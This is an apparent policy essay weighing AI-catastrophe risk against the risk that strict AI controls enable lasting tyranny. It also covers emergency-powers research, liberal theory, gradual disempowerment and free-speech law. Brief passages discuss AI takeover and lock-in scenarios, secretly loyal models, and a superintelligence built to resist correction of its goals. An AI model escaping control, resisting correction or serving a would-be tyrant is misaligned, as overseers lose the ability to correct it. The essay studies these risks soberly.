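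The first people to run a strong AI authority may use its power well, but they will not hold it for ever. According to The New Zealand Initiative's *Liberal democracy suffers its great leap backward*, 44 countries are moving towards authoritarian rule, and Britain and the United States recently joined the list of declining democracies. The figures come from V-Dem, a Swedish institute that uses expert ratings to measure democracy. A legislature that creates such an authority therefore has to consider what a much worse government would do with it.

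### How AI could make a tyranny last

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) considers whether a totalitarian government could last indefinitely. He had already argued, in a passage published by Econlib (2005), that the main obstacle is succession, because a totalitarian regime survives only if its next leaders still believe in it. While freer countries exist, the regime must let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what they learn weakens their belief. Caplan therefore fears any technology that solves the problem of succession, and any movement towards world government, which would have no freer rivals.

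Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. If the risk were the same every year, that would be about 0.5% per century. In an extract published by Econlib (2008), he admits that the estimate involves guesswork, and warns that people who want a world government to prevent global catastrophes may be preparing the way for this greater threat. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice, puts the chance of lasting totalitarianism below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. These figures are useful mainly for showing what people who have thought about the question believe.

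Founders usually lose control of their institutions eventually, because they die, their successors reinterpret their instructions, and officials have ambitions of their own. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can, founders could preserve a detailed set of values perfectly and build an institution that would very probably pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

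The technical case rests on the fact that computers can copy a file exactly and detect damage by comparing the copies. Suppose an archive keeps five copies, each with an independent 1% chance of an error at a given point between checks. A majority of the copies will be wrong there about once in 100,000 checks, and adding copies makes this rarer. Later readers might twist a written constitution, so the archive could also hold an AI system that judges as the founders would, which the institution could consult whenever a new question arose. The institution could also compare its AI workers, including its police and soldiers, with stored originals and replace any whose goals had drifted.

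A human ruler could use AI to lock in power only if designers can make an AI system reliably pursue the goals they choose. Some proposals would pause AI development until researchers solve this problem, known as misalignment. If the pause succeeds, the researchers will also have produced the tool a ruler needs to make a tyranny permanent, at a time when one authority may already control the AI chips.

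Goldstein and Salib reply that the argument assumes a single unchallenged institution. They are right, since perfect record-keeping doesn't defeat a rival army, but their reply does little to defend a worldwide authority, which could become that institution. Rose Hadshar, who studies concentrations of power at the research organisation Forethought, told Qureshi in December 2025 that a few governments might also be able to divide the world between them permanently if AI systems could enforce their agreements for ever. She said it was not clear that this would be technically possible.

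### The record of emergency powers

No government has severely restricted AI for long enough to show how enforcing the restriction changes the government itself. The closest evidence comes from states of emergency, in which a government takes extra powers to meet a threat. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency.

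Lührmann and Rooney described the method behind an earlier version of the study in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). They matched V-Dem's ratings, which identified 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown, with records of declared emergencies, and allowed for other influences such as economic development and inequality. When an emergency coincided with a significant decline, the democracy later collapsed in 86% of cases.

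An increase of 75% can still leave the risk low. If 4% of democracies would have eroded anyway, 7% would erode under an emergency. The estimate also isn't very stable, since the earlier version put the increase at 59%. The comparison can't show that emergencies caused all of the additional decline, because a leader who already intends to dismantle a democracy has good reason to declare an emergency. Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, therefore treat emergencies as a possible symptom of democratic decline that may also speed it up.

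In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) compared what governments did under 853 declared emergencies with what their constitutions allowed. They classed 115 of the emergencies, about 13%, as unlawful, including some that governments kept in force beyond the legal limit. Autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies did, and political turmoil led to unlawful emergencies more often than natural disasters did. Emergencies were also more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. Some governments may have bypassed the extra check, so adding more approvals may not make a dangerous power safe.

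The pattern changed during the pandemic. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and that a better rule of law was associated with a higher risk of them. One plausible explanation is that a government bound by strict rules is more likely to break one when it acts in a hurry. Unlawful conduct is therefore an imperfect measure of tyranny.

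The cause of the emergency also matters. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz studied established democracies from 1973 to 2018 and found that democracy declined after emergencies declared over man-made events at home, but not after those declared over natural disasters. But in *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) found that even in natural disasters of similar severity, more people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency power. They think the most likely reason is that governments used disasters as a pretext for gaining power. An AI emergency would probably resemble the man-made kind, since the government would be suspicious of companies, researchers and citizens, including some of its critics.

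A government can use emergency powers against its opponents, as Turkey's did after a failed coup in 2016. President Erdoğan's government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups, according to Lührmann and Rooney. In Hungary, parliament gave Prime Minister Viktor Orbán indefinite power to rule by decree in March 2020, according to V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding*. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* adds that Hungary had by then been under one emergency or another since 2015, and that the powers often had nothing to do with the crisis. The institute examined five countries where democracy had already declined substantially, so its cases show how abuse happens but not how often. It also acknowledges that many democracies have come through emergencies intact.

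Emergency powers can also outlast their purpose even when no one uses them to destroy a democracy. A US Senate committee found in 1973 that four outdated emergencies were still in force, including a banking emergency from 1933, as Little recounts for the History Channel's website. Congress responded in 1976 with a law that ends each emergency after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents have renewed some for decades. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 33 emergencies declared between November 1979 and 14 September 2001, nine of which were still being renewed in 2025 and 2026. The oldest dates from the Iran hostage crisis, which ended in 1981.

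According to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, Congress has almost never held the reviews the law requires every six months, and it needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a president's veto. Most of the nine old emergencies concern foreign sanctions, trade or terrorism, and they did not turn the United States into a dictatorship. But they show that an expiry date does little to limit emergency powers if the person who holds them can extend them.

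None of these studies measures the risk from an AI law. Their evidence applies less directly to a licensing statute that a legislature debates and passes normally than to restrictions that a government imposes by declaring AI a national emergency, or that let officials act first and justify themselves later.

### Comparing the risks

Suppose a measure lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe by *a* and raises the probability of permanent tyranny by *t*. Let *A* stand for how bad the AI catastrophe would be and *T* for how bad the tyranny would be. If the measure has no other costs, it is worth adopting when

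*a* × *A* > *t* × *T*, or equivalently, when *T*/*A* < *a*/*t*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a measure cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 6% but raises the chance of permanent tyranny from 1% to 3%. The first risk falls by 4 percentage points and the second rises by 2, so the measure does more good than harm as long as tyranny is less than twice as bad as the AI catastrophe. If the chance of tyranny instead rises by 5 points, to 6%, the measure does more harm than good when tyranny is more than 0.8 times as bad. The table shows two other cases.

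| Invented case | Fall in AI catastrophe | Rise in permanent tyranny | The measure fails if tyranny is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict measure, moderate political danger | 4 points | 2 points | 2 times as bad |
| Strict measure, greater political danger | 4 points | 5 points | 0.8 times as bad |
| Strict measure that rivals largely evade | 1 point | 2 points | 0.5 times as bad |
| Light testing rule | 0.5 points | 0.05 points | 10 times as bad |

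People disagree about how bad a permanent tyranny would be. Some will set *T* below *A* because extinction ends every future life, whereas people under a tyranny would go on living, and many of their lives might still be worth having. Others believe a future of vast and inescapable suffering would be worse than no future, and they will set *T* higher. Liberals who value freedom for its own sake have another reason to set it higher. The strict measure with moderate political danger remains justified across much of this range of values for *T*, but the one with greater political danger does not.

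The two sides must also describe the catastrophe consistently. "AI catastrophe" often includes disasters that kill many people but leave civilisation able to recover. If only 1 of the 4 points in the example is extinction, and the other 3 are disasters a tenth as bad, the measure prevents the equivalent of 1.3 points of extinction. If it also raises the risk of permanent tyranny by 2 points, it does more harm than good when such tyranny is more than 0.65 times as bad as extinction. Proponents who justify a worldwide authority by how bad extinction would be should therefore count only the extinction risk at full weight.

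The risk from a standing authority also depends on how long it lasts, because it can be captured in any year that it exists. Suppose it adds a 0.1% chance of permanent tyranny each year, and researchers make AI safe within five years, so all 4 points of benefit come in that period. If the authority then dissolves, it has added about 0.5 points of risk, and the measure is worthwhile unless tyranny is more than eight times as bad as the catastrophe averted. If it lasts fifty years, it has added about 4.9 points, and the measure is worthwhile only if tyranny is less than about 0.8 times as bad. An annual chance of 0.1% is about twenty times the rate implied by Caplan's estimate, so this authority would have to be unusually dangerous. Still, whether a temporary power ends could matter more than whether the original threat was real, so the American record of renewals is relevant even though those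 emergencies did comparatively little harm.

Nobody can measure *a* or *t* to within a percentage point, and a determined advocate can choose numbers that support either answer. The formula is most useful for spotting arguments that omit one of them. A proponent who presents slower AI progress as the only downside of a worldwide cap treats *t* as zero, and a critic who discusses only tyranny treats *a* as zero.

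### Objections to the argument from tyranny

Supporters of strict measures can reply that tyrannies have ended in the past, whereas extinction would be permanent. 80,000 Hours notes that war, resistance and failed succession have usually brought down totalitarian states. Nazi Germany lasted twelve years and the Soviet Union about seven decades. This answers critics who treat every tyranny as permanent. If a measure raises the chance of tyranny by 5 percentage points but only one tyranny in five becomes permanent, the chance of permanent tyranny rises by 1 point, though even a temporary tyranny would be terrible.

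The reply is much weaker against a world authority backed by advanced AI, because the usual causes of collapse might no longer apply. Hadshar points out that rival powers conquered Nazi Germany and visibly outcompeted the Soviet Union, and a world authority would have no such rivals. Tyrants have also needed many people to cooperate. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-Yeol, declared martial law and ordered the army to seize the parliament building. The Israel Democracy Institute attributes his failure to rapid public mobilisation, the efforts of parliamentary staff and some hesitation within the security forces. Machines that obeyed one person would carry out such orders without hesitation, so recovery from tyranny may be less likely in future than it has been in the past.

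Another reply is that AI may concentrate power even if governments leave it alone. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho 2025) explores an unlikely but severe outcome in which AGI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Hadshar describes how this might happen. People have political influence partly because governments and employers need their work, and that influence shrinks if AI can do the work. A company could also secretly train its models to be loyal to its chief executive and then sell them to the government. Elections might continue while a small group made the important decisions. Howard, who opposes licensing, agrees that strong forces already push AI towards centralisation, including the data that large companies collect and their use of AI to build better AI.

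This objection holds because the comparison should start from the risk of tyranny that exists without any restriction. Suppose that risk is a 1% chance of permanent tyranny by a government and a 2% chance of permanent tyranny by a company. If a measure raises the government risk to 3% but cuts the company risk to 0.5%, the total rises by only half a percentage point. If the measure also cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 4 points, it would be worthwhile unless tyranny was more than eight times as bad as the catastrophe.

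Hadshar warns that official oversight of AI companies could make a company coup less likely while making it easier for officials to abuse their position. Even an audit for secret loyalties has this drawback, because it would remove any mechanism a well-meaning company had built in to disable its systems if a government misused them to seize power. Hadshar said she saw no robust answer to whether companies or governments deserve more trust. The fear of private power therefore supports measures that leave companies and governments able to check each other much more than it supports a single national project.

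The most successful reply is that mild measures carry little of this danger. A duty to publish safety plans or report accidents gives nobody control of a decisive resource, so it does little to make tyranny possible. From the New World's *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism* ignores this difference when it describes the standards and licences in the 2023 white paper as total authoritarianism. Howard argues more carefully, but he too extends his worry to every rule meant to make models safe during development. His claim that a licensing board could become the most powerful group in the world fits a board that can refuse anyone for any reason much better than one with limits such as the listed grounds and court review in Anthropic's framework.

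Even a mild rule could make a severe one easier to impose. A later government could use a register of large data centres, for example, to find the buildings it wanted to seize, though data centres of that size are hard to hide and a determined government could probably find them anyway. An authority that can already switch off other people's chips or take their models is much more dangerous, because whoever captures it can use those powers at once.

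## Do the usual arguments for markets and democracy hold once AI is very capable?

The case against central control depends partly on how well liberal institutions would work instead. Most arguments for markets and democracy come from a world in which people do nearly all the work, fight the wars and make the decisions. In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib ask which of those arguments would survive very capable AI, explosive economic growth and the settlement of space. For each standard argument, they identify the conditions it needs and check whether the future is likely to remove them. They conclude that most of the arguments hold and that several get stronger. In an interview with Forethought, they said their "null hypothesis" was that today's liberal institutions may already hold most of the answers.

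Some writers compare present fears about AI with those of Karl Marx, who saw growing fortunes and downward pressure on wages in early industrial economies and predicted a crisis that only a new system could resolve. Wages rose instead, and democracies built welfare states that nobody in Marx's day could have described in detail. The comparison is a good reason to be modest about predicting collapse, but it is weaker as evidence about AI, because industrial workers gained power from the factories' need for labour, and very capable AI could remove that need.

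### Markets and the planner's problem

Markets both aggregate and elicit information, and Goldstein and Salib use this distinction to answer the suggestion that an advanced AI could succeed where Soviet planners failed. Aggregating means combining facts that somebody could already write down, which computers have made much easier to do without markets. Eliciting means getting people to reveal what they cannot put into words. For example, a commuter may not know what an extra half hour at home is worth until a landlord offers a closer flat for $200 more a month. In 1968 Hayek went further and claimed that some of this tacit knowledge does not exist until people face real prices. If so, even an AI planner with a complete record of the commuter's life would not know what that half hour is worth to them.

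A sufficiently good AI might still predict what the commuter would choose, but it would have to learn from choices people had already made at real prices, and there are none for a new product. The knowledge argument is therefore strongest where the economy is changing fast, as most people expect it to with very capable AI.

Another argument for markets is that they allocate goods efficiently. Economists call an allocation Pareto efficient if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. The first welfare theorem states that a competitive market reaches such an allocation under certain conditions. The second states that a market can reach any efficient allocation if the government first redistributes wealth in the right way. When the conditions hold, even a perfect AI planner could not make everyone better off than the market does, and could at best reach the same result more cheaply.

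The conditions are demanding. No buyer or seller can have power over prices, prices must include harms and benefits to outsiders, and bargaining and information must cost very little. An efficient allocation can also be terrible, and may even leave one person owning everything. Goldstein and Salib rely on taxes and transfers to correct this, but the second welfare theorem needs transfers that do not change how people behave, and most real taxes do.

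The dispute is therefore about market failures, some of which Goldstein and Salib expect to shrink. AI could make it cheaper to check quality, detect fraud and monitor contracts, and people who lived for millennia would have selfish reasons to care about the distant future. Monopoly and harm to outsiders are harder cases.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who write about the far future, worry that whoever first reaches resources in space will keep them indefinitely. Goldstein and Salib reply that early advantages need not last. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie once had enormous leads in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor US Steel dominates world markets today. Owners sell to people who can use a resource better, and holding out for a higher price encourages others to invent substitutes. Governments can also break up a monopoly, as the United States did with Standard Oil.

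Breaking up a monopoly requires a government stronger than the company. Carvalho describes a possible world in which a few AI companies control much of the world's cognitive labour, become part of the security state and punish countries or rival firms by denying them essential services. Standard Oil had no such power over the officials who broke it up. But this scenario requires the leading companies to have lasting protection from competitors, which they would not have if others could imitate them cheaply.

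Goldstein and Salib expect most harm to outsiders to stay local, as it does in a car crash, while the benefits of scientific discoveries spread to everyone. AI might also help officials measure harms and tax them accurately, which is plausible for pollution. An engineered pandemic or an AI system that escaped control would be an exception, because it would harm everyone at once, and no developer could bargain with eight billion people beforehand or compensate them afterwards. The paper gives good reasons to leave most of the AI economy to markets, but those reasons do not apply to catastrophic risks. Goldstein and Salib would probably agree, since their liberalism includes governments that correct market failures.

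### Why a leader would keep serving voters

Goldstein and Salib concede that one familiar argument for democracy will probably weaken. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority is more reliable than any single voter. With 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If AI advisers made every voter right 99% of the time, majority voting could add at most one percentage point of accuracy.

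The stronger arguments concern what leaders want. Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in 2003, assumes that leaders want to stay in power. The selectorate is everyone who has a role in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part whose support is enough to keep the leader in office. Under majority rule, that coalition is just over half the voters. In an autocracy, it may be a few generals and officials.

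Suppose a leader in a country of a million voters can spend $1 billion either on cash for supporters or on roads and schools worth $3,000 to each person. With a winning coalition of 1,000, each supporter could receive $1 million, so cash buys more loyalty. With a coalition of 500,001, the cash comes to about $2,000 each, so roads and schools win more support. They become the better choice once the coalition exceeds about 333,000. The argument doesn't assume a kind leader or wise voters, and Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why a larger or richer society would be different.

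Capable AI could shrink the coalition a ruler needs to stay in power. A dictator today needs soldiers, police and officials, who can demand rewards or refuse orders. Goldstein and Salib discussed with Forethought how loyal AI bureaucrats and armies could remove the need for a human winning coalition and make autocracy more competitive. Selectorate theory explains why elected leaders serve the public as long as elections decide who governs, but not why a leader with an obedient army would accept defeat.

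The commitment argument has a similar weakness. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson modelled democracy as a bargain between a rich elite and a poor majority that might revolt. The elite would rather pay higher taxes than face a revolution, but the poor expect it to stop paying once the danger passes. Suppose revolt is a real threat in one year out of five, and the elite promises $100 a person every year. Without the vote, the poor can count on the money only in those years, an average of $20 a year. If they think a revolution would be worth $50 a year, they will revolt. Giving them the vote prevents this because they can then set taxes every year, and the elite cannot easily take the vote back.

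If AI surveillance made revolt hopeless, the elite would not need this bargain. Goldstein and Salib reply that new weapons might make citizens more dangerous to their leaders, as Bostrom's hypothesis suggests, and that AI agents might have their own goals and demand a bargain too. Neither reply is very comforting, because cheap weapons of mass destruction are Bostrom's reason for considering worldwide surveillance, and an AI army that bargained with its commanders would be misaligned.

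The historical evidence for the commitment argument may also be weaker than the model implies. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviews the research and finds it unlikely that fear of an armed public was the main cause of modern democracy. He gives more weight to rulers' need for large armies, tax revenue and educated workers, and notes that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Automation could remove all these needs. An established democracy might survive this, since its citizens would still have their votes, courts and parties. But von Knebel cites a 2021 finding that only a fifth of democracies avoid breakdown once they begin to slide towards autocracy.

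The argument from error correction, the ability to remove bad leaders and reverse bad policies, holds up better than the others. Goldstein and Salib expect this ability to become more valuable, because policies will be harder to judge in advance and mistakes could last longer, for example if technology extends a dictator's life. If elections are held every four years and voters have an even chance of reversing a bad policy at each one, the policy will last eight years on average, whereas a long-lived dictator might keep it for centuries. But elections cannot correct mistakes that leave people dead or unable to vote, such as extinction or the permanent tyranny that critics of central control fear.

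Democracies would also have to decide whether AI systems could vote. Copying an AI is much cheaper than raising a child, so if every AI had a vote, whoever bought the most compute could decide the election. Goldstein and Salib suggest excluding AIs that only carry out a particular person's wishes, capping the share of votes that AIs can cast, or limiting their reproduction, and they would put many such rules into constitutions. So although they defend liberalism, they are open to a legal limit on creating AI systems.

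### Aiming higher than liberalism

Some writers want society to aim for a better future than ordinary liberal government may reach. MacAskill proposes "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society could steer itself towards a wonderful outcome. Formally, it is a society whose expected value (the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability) is at least half the value of the best feasible future. Most liberals would welcome the features he suggests, which include abundance, trade, scientific knowledge and better collective decisions.

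Goldstein and Salib object to the threshold in MacAskill's formal definition of viatopia. They imagine a small group with good morals that plans to seize power, end democracy and steer society indefinitely. The plan has a 20% chance of success, and success would yield 50% of the greatest possible value, so the expected yield is 10%. The liberal path is certain to yield 45%, which is far better on average, but only seizing power offers any chance of crossing the threshold. Someone who cared only about crossing it might therefore choose to seize power. Goldstein and Salib say they are not certain which option viatopianism recommends.

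These invented numbers illustrate a danger in chasing a threshold. They are not evidence that liberalism produces more value, because that is one of the assumptions behind them. Another is that a failed seizure of power leaves nothing of value. If failure left liberal society undamaged, the illiberal plan would yield 46% on average (10% from success and 36% from failure), slightly more than the liberal path. That is much too favorable to coups, but it shows how heavily the comparison depends on the damage done by failure. A third assumption is that the liberal path is safe. With a 30% chance of ending in extinction, it would yield 31.5%, still about three times the 10% that the illiberal plan yields if failure leaves nothing.

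MacAskill and Toby Ord have also proposed a "long reflection", in which society would first make itself safe from calamity and then debate what a good future is. MacAskill thinks this would be worth spending many centuries on. Goldstein and Salib point out that a liberal economy keeps changing while people debate. At 3% growth a year, output would be more than 350 times as large after 200 years. To keep the world stable enough for the debate, somebody might have to block even modest growth, and perhaps ban AI development and the settlement of space. A superintelligent AI could do all the reflecting in an hour, but people would still have to choose whether to obey its conclusions or treat them as one more opinion.

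This charge is fair if the reflection requires the whole economy to stand still, but less fair if it only requires postponing a few irreversible acts. MacAskill's examples are locking in values and settling other star systems. A society could forbid such acts while ordinary growth continued, much as constitutions already put some decisions beyond a simple majority. Somebody would still have to decide which acts were irreversible and stop anyone who disagreed from going ahead. A proposal to pause AI until society is ready faces the same problem, and "ready" is even harder to define than "irreversible".

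### When states no longer need their citizens

People might also lose control without a coup. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen through a long series of ordinary decisions to replace people with AI. They distinguish the explicit control people have through voting and buying from the implicit influence they have because economies, cultures and states need them. Implicit influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

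In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income and consumer spending is about 70% of it, so the economy largely consists of people working for other people. States also depend on people to pay taxes and to serve as police and soldiers. If AI systems did most of the work and policing, politicians might lose many of their reasons to respect citizens' rights, even if all those rights remained in law.

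This result could come about without anyone wanting it, because companies and states that insisted on human decisions would fall behind those that did not. Losses in one area would also spread to others, since companies that grew rich from AI could lobby for laws that favoured more automation. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence policy and public attitudes. In the milder outcome they describe, people are rich but no longer steer society. In the worst, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume technological progress will continue without interruption.

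Goldstein and Salib reply that if AI displaced most workers, a majority would demand redistribution because voters do not want to starve, and the people who received the money would still shape the economy through what they bought. The taxes would have to be high. If labour's share of income fell from 60% to 5%, and workers owned no capital, the government would have to tax all other income at about 58% to replace what they had lost.

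Kulveit and colleagues fear that a state living on AI profits would behave like a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and has little need to tax or consult its people. Goldstein and Salib answer that the theory of rentier states concerns income from abroad that a few people can collect, as in a Gulf monarchy that owns its oil. If private citizens owned the AI, they could refuse to pay taxes or threaten to stop production, so the state would still depend on them. If one company owned all of it, the majority could vote to tax the company heavily or expropriate it. Goldstein and Salib add that Norway has great resource wealth, largely under state control, and remains responsive to its voters.

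This corrects the comparison but leaves much of the problem unsolved. A state that depends on the owners of AI depends on the whole public only if ownership is broad. Goldstein and Salib argue that redistribution would broaden it, while Carvalho expects elites to have no incentive to support redistribution once they no longer need other people's labour. A vote to expropriate a company also has little effect unless police and courts enforce it, and they might rely on AI supplied by that company.

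Research that von Knebel cites suggests that elites have accepted democracy more readily when they could move their wealth abroad, because this limited how much voters could tax them. A 58% tax might therefore fail if the owners of AI could leave, and would give them a strong reason to oppose democracy if they could not. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told 80,000 Hours that many people whose only income came from the state would become something like full-time activists, because persuading the government would be their only way to get ahead.

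Human work may keep more of its value than people in this debate assume. Goldstein and Salib point out that even if AI were better at everything, its time would be limited, and people could earn good wages from tasks that were not worth an AI's time. This would no longer hold if AI's growth depended on something scarce that people also need to live, such as energy. They do not claim to know which outcome is more likely. Their optimism about redistribution is therefore best read as a forecast about democracies that keep control of their police and armies.

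### The narrow corridor

Liberty can also fail because the state is too weak. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, apply another of Acemoglu and Robinson's ideas, the "narrow corridor". Inside it, the state is strong enough to keep order and protect rights, and society is strong enough to restrain the state. The "despotic Leviathan", a state that crushes society, lies on one side of the corridor, and the "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to protect anyone, lies on the other. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) places Britain and the United States inside the corridor, China since 1949 and Iran since 1979 on the despotic side, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo near the absent extreme.

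The corridor is narrow because state and society both keep trying to gain power, and a new technology can suddenly favour either. AI could help a state enforce every law perfectly. In 2022 a US regulator had Tesla recall self-driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, behaviour it had learned from human drivers. Police usually overlook this when people do it, but the software made every case visible. Bullock and colleagues think that enforcing laws so strictly against people would be draconian, because many laws rely on officials' discretion. Widely available AI could instead help people hide their finances and identities until the state could no longer govern.

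So a restriction on AI does not always make a society less free, because a government that cannot stop criminals from using AI to shut down hospitals also fails to protect liberty. Bullock and colleagues accept that public safety may require limits on access to some powerful AI capabilities, as it does with dangerous biotechnology. They also warn that AI inside government will concentrate decisions in very few hands unless its designers prevent this. They favour techniques that let an inspector check one fact without seeing the rest of the data, which might reduce the surveillance needed to monitor general-purpose chips. But they offer no way to measure how close a country is to either edge of the corridor, so two people who accept the framework can still disagree about whether a particular law is dangerous.

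### A developer too strong to resist

The essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* describes a faster route to the despotic side. Its central claim is that whoever controls the first artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI that far exceeds human abilities, could defeat any opposition, including an army sent to seize the system. Liberal democracy would then survive only with that person's permission, even if a democracy had built the system and it did exactly what its controller wanted.

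The essay describes two ways out. First, the AI system itself might protect liberal democracy and refuse orders to violate people's liberties. It would also have to resist attempts to change this goal, so its designers could not correct a mistake in how they defined it. Second, AI might improve slowly, with control of each generation spread widely and no new generation able to overpower all the copies of the one before. Suppose the world runs 1,000 copies of an old system and one developer runs 50 copies of a new one. If the copies' strengths add up, the developer cannot win while each new copy is less than 20 times as strong as an old one.

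Readers of the essay replied that several superintelligent systems might exist at once, and that a government would notice a dangerous project and take it over before it finished. One pointed out that Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, did not seize power. His example is less reassuring because he would have needed help from aircrews and officers, while the essay imagines a weapon that requires no such help.

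The essay's conclusion depends mainly on whether one developer gains a large and sudden lead. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious path from AGI in a liberal democracy to a single dominant institution, but such a lead would be one. If such a lead is the main danger, liberals have their own reason to support a rule that slows the leading developer, because the rule could preserve the balance of power their institutions depend on. The same reasoning counts against a single national project.

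### Permanent institutions and temporary emergencies

Goldstein and Salib are mainly concerned with which institutions would produce the best far future. Emergency measures raise the separate question of whether a five- or ten-year restriction would help liberal institutions survive long enough to govern that future. A person can believe that markets and elections should run a civilisation spread across many planets and still support a temporary halt to dangerous AI training. Liberal states have imposed quarantines and wartime controls without making them permanent.

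Goldstein and Salib prefer whatever yields the most expected value, a standard that could even favour such a halt. If extinction and permanent tyranny are equally bad and the halt has no other downsides, it meets that standard whenever it lowers the chance of extinction by more than it raises the chance of tyranny.

Liberals who value freedom for its own sake may reach a similar position. In *The Freedom of Future People*, Schmidt (2023) argues that they should care about the freedom of people not yet born, including those in the far future, and that this plausibly justifies some restrictions. Goldstein and Salib defend liberal institutions mainly for the welfare they produce, by which they mean people getting what they prefer. Neither version of liberalism rules out emergency measures in principle.

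The theory in *Liberalism Forever* is more useful for judging how an emergency measure would end. In the commitment model, the poor distrust the elite's promise because the elite can break it once the threat of revolt has passed. A government's promise to give up control of AI in five years has the same weakness if whoever holds the power can extend it, as with American emergency powers. The promise is more credible if voters can remove the officials in charge and a court can enforce the deadline, as long as the police and the army would still obey the court.

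## When do AI safety rules restrict free expression?

An AI safety rule can restrict expression by stopping researchers from publishing findings, stopping developers from publishing code or weights, limiting what a model says, or limiting what users may ask and read. Under American law, research has the strongest claim to protection and weights probably have the weakest. A user's question also has a strong claim because it is the user's own speech, but courts have only begun to consider whether the model's answer is protected. Other rules require developers to publish information they would rather keep private, and a legal challenge to one of these rules could affect safety laws in several states.

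### What American courts ask

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from abridging the freedom of speech or of the press, and both people and companies can invoke it. Courts are most hostile to prior restraint, which blocks speech before it is published. According to The Conversation, a government should not be able to block a newspaper story, but it can prosecute the paper afterwards if the story broke the law. Prior restraint does more damage than later punishment because the public never learns what it missed. The rule against it has exceptions. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let judges close scandalous newspapers, but it accepted that a government at war could stop a paper from printing the sailing dates of troopships.

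Courts also ask whether a rule targets content or conduct. If it targets what a message says, they apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few rules pass this test. If the rule targets conduct and limits speech only as a side effect, the government faces an easier test. In 1968 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who burned his draft card in protest, because the government had reasons to preserve the cards that were unrelated to his opinions.

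A cap on the number of chips in a data centre regulates conduct, even if someone would have used the chips to train a model that writes essays. A ban on models discussing vaccines regulates content. So does a requirement that models refuse requests for nerve-gas recipes, though the government's interest in that case is extremely compelling.

### Publishing research

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents. He had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, arguing that information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the start, no matter who works it out.

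In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb would take the resources of a country, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would infringe the right to publish, while wrongly allowing it could lead to a nuclear war that left nobody with any rights. Supporters of strict AI controls often make the same comparison.

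The order lasted about six months. In September another newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, the government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article. No higher court decided whether Warren was right, so the case is weak as a precedent. But it shows that a judge may block publication when the feared harm is mass death, and that such an order may fail when outsiders can work out the secret themselves.

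Most AI research is much further from a weapon than Morland's article was, so a general ban on publishing training methods would probably fail in an American court. A research ban in a treaty would probably fail too, because a treaty can't override the First Amendment. The government would have a better case against publishing a specific method for making a pathogen deadlier.

Researchers can also choose to keep a discovery secret. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) reported that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed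 to resist quantum computers. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

The companies' silence raises no First Amendment problem, since the right to speak includes the right not to. Other researchers also remain free to look for the same weaknesses and publish them, whereas an order like Warren's threatens people with punishment for speaking. But that freedom means voluntary secrecy is easily broken. If two companies found weaknesses independently, a third group may find them too and may be less careful with them.

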